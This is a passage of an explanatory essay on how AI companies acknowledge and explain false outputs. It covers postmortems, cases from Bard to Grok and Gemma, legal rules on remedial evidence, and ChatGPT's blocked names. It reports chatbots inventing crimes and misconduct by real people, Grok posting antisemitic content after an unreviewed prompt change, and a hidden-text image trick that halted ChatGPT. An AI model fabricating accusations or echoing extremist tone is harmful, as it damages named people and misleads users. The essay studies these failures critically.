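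Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three new problems. In March 2026 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. Later that month a bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April a new system prompt instruction to keep messages short made its code worse. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20.

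Anthropic began to look into complaints in early March, but its tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first, as did its staff's own use. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests run during the investigation revealed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different versions of the product from the public. Meanwhile, a user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ says the postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms match closely.

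Anthropic's 2025 promises mainly concerned its serving systems, and the 2026 faults were in the product built around the model, so it would be too harsh to say the company broke its promises. In 2026 it could immediately rule out the serving systems, which may mean that the new tests there worked. But the promise of more sensitive tests clearly didn't cover enough, and the 2026 account doesn't mention the earlier commitments. It makes new ones, including a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and gradual releases for risky changes. A follow-up date in the 2025 postmortem would have obliged Anthropic to report on the old promises before making more.

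### Outages get a routine account

Both companies treated these accounts as unusual. In a post on the serving faults, quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail. Companies publish accounts of outages much more routinely. *OpenAI: Internal Experiment Caused Elevated Errors* (Montti, 2025) covers one such write-up, about a 91-minute failure that February.

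OpenAI (2026) used a similar format for its postmortem of an outage on July 25, 2026, with headings for the impact, root cause, resolution and prevention. ChatGPT and other services failed for some users between 1:59 and 2:50 a.m. Pacific time, and again between 4:24 and 4:58. A configuration update had cut off a login service. Engineers undid the update, but a separate bug let an automated system install it again.

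| | OpenAI, sycophancy | Anthropic, 2025 serving faults | OpenAI, 2026 outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | No count | Shares of requests and of some users | "Some users" |
| Duration | Dates | Dates for each fault | Times to the minute |
| Cause | Tentative | Specific, with some doubt about which models it affected | Specific |
| Why safeguards failed | Detailed | Detailed | Brief |
| Evidence of repair | Return to the old version | No ongoing problems in monitoring | Service recovered |
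| Follow-up date | None | None | None |

Companies don't routinely publish postmortems for false statements as they do for outages. After the Kirk shooting, people whom chatbots had wrongly accused got, at best, a sentence or two relayed by a journalist. Outages are easier to time and explain, but incentives matter too. Outages affect paying customers, who can leave, while Velling isn't a customer. Admitting that logins failed for 85 minutes is also much less risky than admitting that a product called an innocent person a criminal.

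### When a developer owes a postmortem

Google advises its teams to decide before an incident what will trigger a postmortem. Its usual triggers include visible disruption above some threshold, slow repair, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem. People find so many factual errors in AI answers that this last trigger would call for too many postmortems. A developer whose models give perhaps millions of false answers a day needs stricter criteria.

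A severe error, such as a false accusation of a crime or medical advice that could kill, deserves a public postmortem even if few people saw it. A less serious error can justify one if it reached many people, especially through a feature that users didn't ask for. Recurrence can also justify one, above all when a false claim returns after the developer has announced a fix, because the original explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

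Any one of these criteria should be enough to justify a postmortem. If a developer multiplied them together, it could dismiss Velling's case because only ten people had read the accusation. Google lets any stakeholder request a postmortem, and an AI developer could give the same right to anyone who is the subject of a damaging false claim. When an error harms one person, it may be best to give that person a full private account and publish a short one that leaves out their name. Developers can cover minor errors with a common cause in one periodic report.

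Some details should stay private. Google keeps anything that might identify a user out of its postmortems, even internal ones, and the patient who asked about Velling should likewise not be recognisable. If a planted page caused the error, the developer may also hold back details that would help someone repeat the attack. It can describe the weakness now and publish the page's exact wording once the fix works.

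Developers can also use security as an excuse to leave out embarrassing details, so they should state what kind of detail they have withheld, why, and until when. Security doesn't justify withholding the date of the first complaint, for example, because an attacker can't use it.

### How courts can use a postmortem

A company's lawyers may worry that a candid postmortem will help the other side in a lawsuit. US law offers some protection through Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Subsequent Remedial Measures*. If a company changes its product after an injury, and the change would have made that injury less likely, the injured person can't use the change as evidence of negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might put off a repair for fear of seeming to admit fault. At least 42 states have evidence codes patterned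 on the federal rules, according to a source cited in *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023).

The rule protects repairs but generally not explanations of what went wrong. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the rule doesn't cover an investigation and report, because only the changes themselves make an accident less likely. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, another federal court relied on that ruling to find that the rule did not bar most of a "Root Cause Investigation Report". Velling's lawyer might therefore be unable to use the developer's new software to prove fault, but could try to use the developer's account of why the old software failed.

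States differ on this point. Massachusetts also excludes the results of a defendant's own investigation into an accident, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence admits a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser as proof of the defect it describes. If a court treated a chatbot as a product, the same email to customers could be much riskier to send in Texas.

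Rule 407 covers only changes made after the injury in the lawsuit, according to the committee notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). If the developer starts checking names more carefully in May, after a complaint from another dentist, and the chatbot accuses Velling in June, the rule doesn't protect the May change in Velling's case. Her lawyer could use that change to argue that the developer already knew about the problem. Developers face this risk especially when errors recur.

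Courts also disagree about whether the change has to be connected to the injury. In one case McQuillan discusses, a federal appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a medical cooling device and held that the manufacturer's reason for changing the label was irrelevant. In another, an Ohio federal court required a causal link because the rule would otherwise have no logical limit. AI companies replace their models often, and a new model that guesses less would have made many earlier errors less likely. Under the appeals court's reading, the rule might exclude evidence of that upgrade in many lawsuits, while under the Ohio court's, the developer would have to connect the upgrade to the error about Velling.

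Even when a repair is protected, a court can admit evidence of it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes the point, proving that precautions were feasible. For example, if a developer claims that nobody could have prevented the error, its opponent may be able to show that the developer made a change a month later that would have prevented it.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes this kind of argument in a California court. Lines attempted suicide in March 2025, and the suit alleges that GPT-4o had encouraged his religious delusions. OpenAI announced an update that October, after which ChatGPT declined to play a divine being, and his lawyers argue that this shows the company had the tools all along. They also quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that statement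 was about the April update, which came out four weeks after the suicide attempt. These are allegations in a complaint, and whether a jury may hear this evidence is a separate question, because California has an evidence rule comparable to the federal one.

A lawyer who read that complaint could reasonably advise silence. A company can also try to keep its investigation from the other side. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, and the work-product rule protects material that a party prepares for litigation. According to *A comprehensive analysis of the subsequent remedial measures rule*, an opponent in some states can obtain accident investigation reports unless one of these protections applies. The protections would probably give little cover to a routine postmortem that the company would have written anyway, and none to one it has already published.

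But silence may protect a developer less than it seems to. The quotation about sycophancy comes from OpenAI's short first post, so keeping the explanation brief didn't prevent the problem. Much of the complaint consists of Lines's own conversations with ChatGPT, which he would have had access to whatever OpenAI published. A vague apology may be the worst option, since it can admit fault without giving the dates and limits that would put the admission in context. A developer can reduce the risk by stating exactly which model, period and fault it means, and by separating confirmed causes from suspected ones.

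### Protected disclosure

Another solution is to change the law so that candour carries less legal risk. Federal law already does this for NTSB accident reports. Under the statute, available on GovInfo, no part of such a report may be used in a civil action for damages over the matters it discusses. Lawyers still disagree about how much this excludes. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the court struck out a report even though the party using it argued that factual information was admissible. CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* argues that, at most, the factual parts are admissible.

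The history of confidential reporting suggests that protecting people who report can matter a great deal. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened its own reporting programme and received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union objected to the regulator receiving the reports and proposed NASA instead. An FAA official also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if they can do so anonymously and without punishment. Because the neutral recipient and the immunity were introduced together, it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

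A reporting system for AI might let developers send full postmortems to a neutral body, which would remove the names and publish the common causes. Companies could then learn about, say, a fault in page-shortening software before it led to a false accusation in their own products. Engineers could also report problems that their managers preferred to ignore.

The serious objection is that protection hides failures from the people they harmed. Aviation gives some support for this concern. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* notes that manufacturers routinely take part in accident investigations and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely get access to the evidence until the investigation is over. Velling would be in an even weaker position, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about what its chatbot told people.

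Copying the aviation rules would also give AI companies more protection than airlines get. The ban on using NTSB reports covers a government investigator's work, not a company's account of its own failure. ASRS protects people who file reports from fines and action against their licences, but it doesn't protect airlines from claims by injured passengers.

A narrower protection seems defensible. It could cover the developer's analysis of the cause if the developer sends it promptly to a neutral body, but not the logs, the outputs, the number of readers or the date of the first complaint. The developer should lose the protection if it does not tell Velling about the error and give her those records. With those records, she could hire her own expert and still bring a case.

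## How AI companies have responded to past errors

AI companies rarely publish a full postmortem when a model makes a false claim, but if the claim embarrasses them, they usually respond in a blog post, a post on X or a statement to a journalist. Readers can compare these responses by what was false, who saw it, how soon the company acknowledged it, what cause it named, what it changed, what evidence it offered, and what happened next.

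### Google's early mistakes

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement for it, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day, although investors were also worried about a rival product from Microsoft.

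In a reply that same day, Google said the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which it was about to begin with outside testers. It didn't explain why nobody had checked the answer. Google had chosen the question and had only a few sentences to verify, so this was probably the easiest error in this section to prevent. It was also one of the least harmful, but it got one of the fastest replies.

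In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the US, and users soon shared screenshots of a summary that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza. A Google spokesperson at first called such errors "isolated examples", the BBC reported in *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. About a week later Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a longer explanation in a blog post, *AI Overviews*.

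Reid's explanation is better than most because it gives causes that readers can check. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?", and almost no serious web page discusses the question. Google calls this a data void. A satirical article filled the void because a geology software company had republished it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the system had misread web pages. Reid added that many of the worst screenshots, such as one about smoking while pregnant, were fakes.

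Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, relied less on satire and potentially misleading forum posts, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search. Reid said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts that Google also shows above its results, but she gave no accuracy figure for either.

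The only precise figure in the post is that Google found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so a summary can be false without breaking them. Counting unique queries also means counting each wording once, so a harmful answer seen by a million people counts the same as one seen by a single person. The rate is about 630,000 times lower than the 9% error rate that Oumi later found, mostly because the two measure different things.

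The glue advice soon came back. In June, a software developer, Colin McMillen, asked Google how much glue to add to pizza, and an AI Overview answered the question. According to 9to5Google, the overview's sources this time were news articles about the original mistake. Google then seems to have turned off the summary for that search. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) compares the episode to an old prank that made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". The comparison isn't exact, because nobody seems to have planned the return of the glue advice.

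### Apple's false headlines

In late 2024, Apple's newer iPhones could combine several notifications into one short AI-written summary without the user asking a question. Summaries of news alerts appeared to come from the news organisation's own app. In November, a ProPublica journalist pointed out a summary of New York Times alerts that wrongly suggested Israel's prime minister had been arrested. In December, a summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself.

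The BBC complained to Apple about the false headline in December 2024. Willison (2024) discussed the headline on December 14, but Apple didn't reply to the BBC until January 6, more than three weeks later. On January 3, Apple's feature showed BBC readers two more false claims: that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the match began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

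Apple first replied that a software update would make it clearer when AI had written a summary, and pointed out that the feature was optional and still in testing. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". That seems right, since a reader who has to check every summary against the article gains little from the summary.

Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps in mid-January, after another faulty summary, this time of a Washington Post story. In a statement quoted in BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple promised improvements but named no cause. Apple also didn't say how many people had received the false headlines. Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, so Apple may have had no central record from which to count them.

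Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. No developer could meet that standard. A more useful demand would have been for Apple to publish the feature's error rate and keep it below a set limit.

Apple brought back notification summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), Apple said it had fixed problems that could cause confusion with headlines. Users could now choose whether to turn the feature on. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a bright red warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning, and an option to report concerns. Asking users to choose was an improvement, but Apple gave no figures from before and after the change,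 so it was hard to tell whether the summaries had become more accurate or only came with more warnings.

### xAI's explanations for Grok

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts. xAI responded within about two days. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt at around 3:15 a.m. on May 14, telling it to give a set answer on a political subject. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that the change had bypassed its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

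xAI restored the earlier prompt. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The account had a time, a cause and specific remedies. However, xAI had used a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored some sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The Decoder notes that xAI then blamed a former OpenAI employee. If one person's unreviewed change could cause a scandal in February, xAI had good reason to fix its review process before May.

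In July Grok generated antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler. These were hate speech more than factual errors, but xAI's response is relevant because it was the most detailed of the group. xAI apologised and said an update had made Grok follow instructions from old code for 16 hours. These included matching the tone of the post it was answering, which could lead it to echo extremists. xAI quoted the lines it held responsible, said it had run experiments to identify them, and then removed the old code.

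That is close to the testing a developer would need for the false claim about Nora Velling, the imaginary dentist, though xAI didn't publish the results. The company also blamed its own software this time, which is harder than blaming a rogue employee.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders somewhat. In July they could see that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and later deleted the line. But the instructions xAI blamed came from old code, so the published prompt may not have shown everything Grok received. Outsiders also can't confirm that the version on GitHub is the one in use. And a prompt doesn't show how xAI trained Grok or which pages Grok retrieved.

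In July 2025, members of Congress asked xAI about the checks it had promised in May, in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The July failure suggests that xAI had focused too narrowly on who could edit the prompt and not enough on what else could change Grok's instructions. It doesn't prove that xAI had neglected the promised checks, because it came from a different part of the system.

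### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

Gemma is a family of fairly small AI models that Google releases for developers to build on. In autumn 2025 someone asked it whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct and linked to news articles that didn't exist.

Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday, October 31. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025). Whitwam describes the company as vague about the reason. In a post on X, quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google wrote that non-developers had reportedly tried to get factual answers from Gemma in AI Studio, a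 use it had never intended.

Google's defense had some merit, since AI Studio required people to confirm that they were developers, and a small model without a search engine will have little information about most people. But this explains how an outsider came to see the accusation, not why Gemma made it. Google had removed the easiest way for the public to see the error, but Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still use Gemma through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. A developer who built a public chatbot on Gemma could pass the same accusation on to thousands of people.

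Three weeks later, Blackburn wrote again to complain that Google had failed to respond meaningfully (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire*, 2025). She had also accused Google of a long history of smearing conservatives. A single false answer is weak evidence of political bias. Google could have tested for bias by asking Gemma the same question about many politicians from both parties, and published the result.

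### Health answers in AI Overviews

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading medical information. One example, reprinted in the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The summary gave many numbers but didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a health charity, warned that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, so someone who needed treatment might not seek it.

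Google removed the summaries for that search and a similar one. It wouldn't discuss individual removals, and said only that it works on "broad improvements" when summaries miss context. The Guardian then searched for "lft reference range", which abbreviates "liver function test", and still got a summary. According to TechBriefly (2026), summaries for such variations were also gone by several hours after the Guardian published its story. As with the false summary about Hunter Kozak, the removal didn't help people who had already read them.

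Google left up other summaries, on cancer and mental health, that experts had criticised. It defended them by saying that they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. A summary can link to a reputable source and still misrepresent it. The Guardian disputed the claim about advice in a later article by Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

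### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR from the day before the November 2026 US midterm elections, covers a test of seven chatbots and AI search features commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers asked each product common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected over 150,000 answers about 63 close races by late October.

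*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The announcement doesn't state how many voting answers each product gave, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

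Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic told NPR the researchers had done part of the test through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable because the product that voters use has extra instructions, but the nonprofit said it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. Anthropic could settle the dispute by running the same questions on its website and publishing the error rate.

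Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's instructions to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice. NPR had run its own smaller test of whether chatbots would suggest candidates, and most did after some pressure. The update concerns endorsements, so it won't correct factual errors like a wrong registration deadline.

Microsoft said it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". It didn't say what the improvements were or whether Copilot's answers had become more accurate. A list of the deadlines Copilot had been getting wrong would have been more useful to voters, with the election a day away.

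Other tests that autumn found similar problems. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, judged 29% of answers to general voting questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Most of these only left out useful information, but ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classes 12% of all answers as potentially misleading. In two of them, the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

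The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and that Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often relied on inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

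OpenAI had tried to prevent such errors by arranging for Democracy Works, a nonprofit, to supply ChatGPT with information on registration, polling places and deadlines, according to Anchor Change. Anthropic had a partnership too. ChatGPT did much better than Claude and Copilot in the test NPR reported, so OpenAI's arrangement may have helped. But it mainly covered voting logistics, and the mistake in Missouri was about which races were on the ballot.

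### The responses compared

| Case | False or misleading output | Who saw it | First reply | Cause named | Remedy | Evidence offered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Telescope's "first" pictures | Viewers of an advert | Same day as the press report | None | Outside testers | None | Bard launched in March |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Glue on pizza | No count | Within days | Forum posts, satire, misread pages | Over a dozen changes | A rate of policy violations | Glue advice returned in June |
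| Apple, 2024–25 | False headlines under the BBC's name | No count | Over three weeks | None | Labels, then suspension | None | Returned with a warning |
| Grok, May 2025 | "White genocide" claims | No count | About two days | Unauthorised prompt change | Old prompt restored, prompts published | The prompts | Antisemitic posts in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic claims | No count | Same day, full account after four days | Instructions in old code | Code removed | Experiments described without results | Kirk errors in September |
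| Gemma, 2025 | Invented sexual misconduct | No count | Hours after the letter | Use by non-developers | Removed from AI Studio | None | Blackburn complained again |
| Health answers, 2026 | Misleading liver test ranges | No count | In the Guardian's coverage | "Miss some context" | Some summaries removed | None | Variant searches lost theirs too |
| Voting answers, 2026 | Wrong deadlines and rules | No count | Within a week of the study | Anthropic: safeguards possibly inactive | Changed instructions, unspecified improvements | None | Election held eight days after the study came out |

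The "who saw it" column is the emptiest because none of these companies said publicly how many people had seen the false output. Apple may not have been able to count them, but Google and xAI ran their products on their own servers and could at least have published an estimate.

### Who takes responsibility

Famous cases like these may be unrepresentative. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied a much larger set, the 962 incidents and 4,743 linked reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed, then read all the reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response.

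The editors define a response as a public, official statement in which a developer or deployer directly acknowledges the incident. They had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only five fit the definition. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers. Some contained a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, in which the company often blamed the user or another firm. Even in the five official statements, the companies said they wanted to learn but didn't say what they had learnt or would do differently.

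Of the eight responses in the table, Reid's blog post and xAI's two accounts clearly meet that definition. All three gave much more information about causes than the five in the study did. The rest were mostly statements to journalists, apart from Google's post about Gemma, which attributed the problem to people using the model who were not its intended users.

Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 with a tagged response. That is 16 incidents, compared with about 22 if the share had been 45%, and the difference could easily be chance. Most of the tagged reports weren't company responses, so the comparison is weak evidence of how companies behave.

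Organisations harmed by AI errors seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users did, though the evidence is tentative. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post. When another of Microsoft's AI products harmed an organisation, the company opened an inquiry within a month.

The later cases fit this fairly well. A senator got Gemma withdrawn within hours, and the BBC got Apple's feature suspended within about five weeks. Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, an activist with a large following, after he sued over false claims by its AI. X gave no public explanation to Michael Mallinson, whom Grok falsely named as the suspect in the Kirk shooting. Publicity may matter more than status, since the BBC and a senator can both turn a complaint into news.

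The database's incidents come mostly from English-language news, a few editors submit many of the reports, and a company's private apology to a victim would not appear in it. The study therefore can't show how often companies respond to errors. It is still good evidence that detailed public explanations are rare, because journalists and editors would be most likely to notice those responses.

### Withdrawal without explanation

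In most of these cases, the company withdrew a product or feature. Apple suspended its summaries, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio and AI Overviews from certain searches. Neither company explained what had gone wrong inside the system in any of those three cases. Perplexity did much the same when it took down its bot after the Kirk shooting.

Withdrawing a feature is a sensible first step, but many companies stop there. Once the feature is off, outsiders can no longer test it, and the company faces less pressure. Withdrawal also lets a company avoid saying that the output was false, which its lawyers may prefer.

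The exceptions were the glue advice and the two Grok failures. In two of these cases, the company could blame something outside the model and its own intentions, a joke on a forum in one and an employee who broke the rules in the other. Such causes are easier to admit than a model's inability to shorten headlines reliably. The July account of Grok fits this explanation less well because xAI blamed its own code, but the posts had caused such an outcry that the company could hardly stay silent.

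The causes may also have been easier to find in those cases. An engineer can find a changed line in a prompt in an afternoon, while Apple might have had to report that a small model sometimes gets headlines wrong and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Such a report would still have been worth publishing, because readers would have learned that the problem was likely to return.

### Blaming the question

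Google said that the bad AI Overviews mostly came from searches "that people don't commonly do", and that some users seemed to be trying to cause errors. It also said that people Gemma wasn't intended for were asking it questions. OpenAI said NPR's test "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That fairly described NPR's attempts to get voting recommendations, but not the larger test of voting facts.

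Companies sometimes have reason to complain that a published error is unrepresentative. A reporter who tries a hundred prompts and publishes the worst answer has shown that an error is possible but not that it is common. People also need to know whether they are likely to encounter it.

Rare questions can be ordinary ones. Google has long said that about 15% of the searches it receives each day are new. Hardly anyone searched for Hunter Kozak before the Kirk shooting, and hardly anyone searches for Nora Velling in a normal week. Private people are data voids in Google's sense, because there is so little about them online. A company that treats errors on rare searches as less important will neglect the people whom a false accusation can hurt most.

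The defence also doesn't fit several of the cases. Apple's users hadn't asked anything. The normal range for a liver test and the voter registration deadline are ordinary things to ask about. The election study used autocomplete suggestions to reflect what people search for.

A developer can choose how its system handles strange questions. After its AI summary recommended eating rocks, Google stopped showing summaries for nonsensical questions, so it could have built the system that way from the start.

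### Errors that came back

Several of these errors returned in some form. The glue advice reappeared within weeks, and Apple's system generated more false headlines after the BBC complained. Grok had problems with its prompt in February, May and July of the same year. The misleading liver summary still appeared when the search was worded differently. Outsiders reported most of these recurrences, and sometimes the company responded only afterward.

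None of the companies published error rates from before and after its fix. Even the most detailed account, xAI's in July, described experiments but not their results. Error rates matter because the usual sign of success, that people stop posting screenshots, is unreliable. People may stop because the error is gone, the feature is off, or they have lost interest.

Some repeated errors are only loosely connected. Grok's July failure involved a new instruction in old code, which is a different fault from the employee's unauthorised edit in May, and it would be unfair to count every bad Grok post as a failure of the May fix. A company could resolve many disputes about whether a fix worked by saying in advance what it should prevent. If xAI had promised in May that no unreviewed change would reach Grok's prompt, anyone could have judged the July failure against that promise.

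### The case for not reporting every error

Companies have a serious argument for saying so little. Reid wrote that with billions of searches a day there are "bound to be some oddities and errors". A newspaper that printed a few hundred articles a day could correct each mistake, but a company can't do the same for perhaps millions of false answers.

Reid also said that Google looks for changes that improve many searches rather than fixing them one by one. That is a better use of engineers' time than explaining every bad answer. If Google had written a report on each viral screenshot in May 2024, it would have spent much of its time on fakes, and people could have missed an important warning among hundreds of reports about odd recipes.

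Publicity can make an error worse. The glue advice reappeared partly because news articles had repeated it, and a detailed company report would have given the system another page to retrieve.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, which found that about 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Given such figures, a company could reasonably say that the press was paying a lot of attention to a rare use.

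A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If Claude had ten million US conversations a week, a figure used only for illustration, about 51,000 would concern elections or voting. If a tenth of those were about how to vote, and a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, about 1,700 people a week would get bad information, mostly just before an election, with no second chance to vote in it.

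The argument from scale also works only for minor errors, not for a false accusation of rape. All the cases in the table had already attracted public attention. Somebody had found each error and told the company about it, so the company didn't have to pick it out from millions of unknown errors.

The argument does support reporting error rates instead of individual mistakes. A company could regularly test a sample of ordinary questions and publish how many answers were false, with separate figures for subjects such as health, voting and accusations against named people. It wouldn't have to discuss every screenshot, and readers could see whether a fix had worked. Google must already have had a figure of this kind in 2024, since it couldn't otherwise have known that AI Overviews were as accurate as featured snippets.

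## Correcting the error and showing that the correction works

A developer can usually stop a particular false answer within hours, but making sure the product doesn't repeat the claim in other words takes much longer. The fastest remedies tend to leave the cause in place. The developer of the chatbot that falsely accused Nora Velling, the imaginary dentist, of fraud has several options. The times given for them are rough estimates.

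| Remedy | Time | Cost | Side effects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the answer or the name | Minutes to hours | Very low | True information disappears too, and namesakes suffer | Other wordings and other products |
| Exclude a source page | Hours | Low | Accurate parts of the page are lost | Copies of the page |
| Change the system prompt | Hours, plus testing | Low | Affects every conversation | The model doesn't always follow it |
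| Check answers against sources | Weeks | Extra computing for every answer | Slower answers, more refusals | The source is wrong or lacks context |
| Edit the model | Hours to days | Moderate | Damage to related knowledge | Other wordings and languages |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | High | New errors elsewhere | The model may still guess |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Loss of the feature | Everyone loses the correct answers too | The same model stays in use elsewhere |

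If engineers have found an ordinary bug, such as software that cuts pages short, they should of course fix that as well.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that ChatGPT would start an answer, delete the text and show an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A filter outside the model looked for these names and ended the chat, whatever the context.

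ChatGPT had made false accusations against at least two of these men. It had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he was the person who had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley, an American law professor, and attributed it to a Washington Post article that didn't exist.

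The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to get ChatGPT to delete personal data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked his name in response to his request. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked for his name to be blocked. Mark Walters, a radio host who was suing OpenAI over a false claim, wasn't blocked.

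OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. It lifted that block within about a week of the Reddit posts but didn't explain the other blocks. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that his name had been blocked for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, found that Turley's name was still blocked in April 2025.

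The filter affected everyone with one of these names. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. People could also use the blocked names to sabotage other users' chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image.

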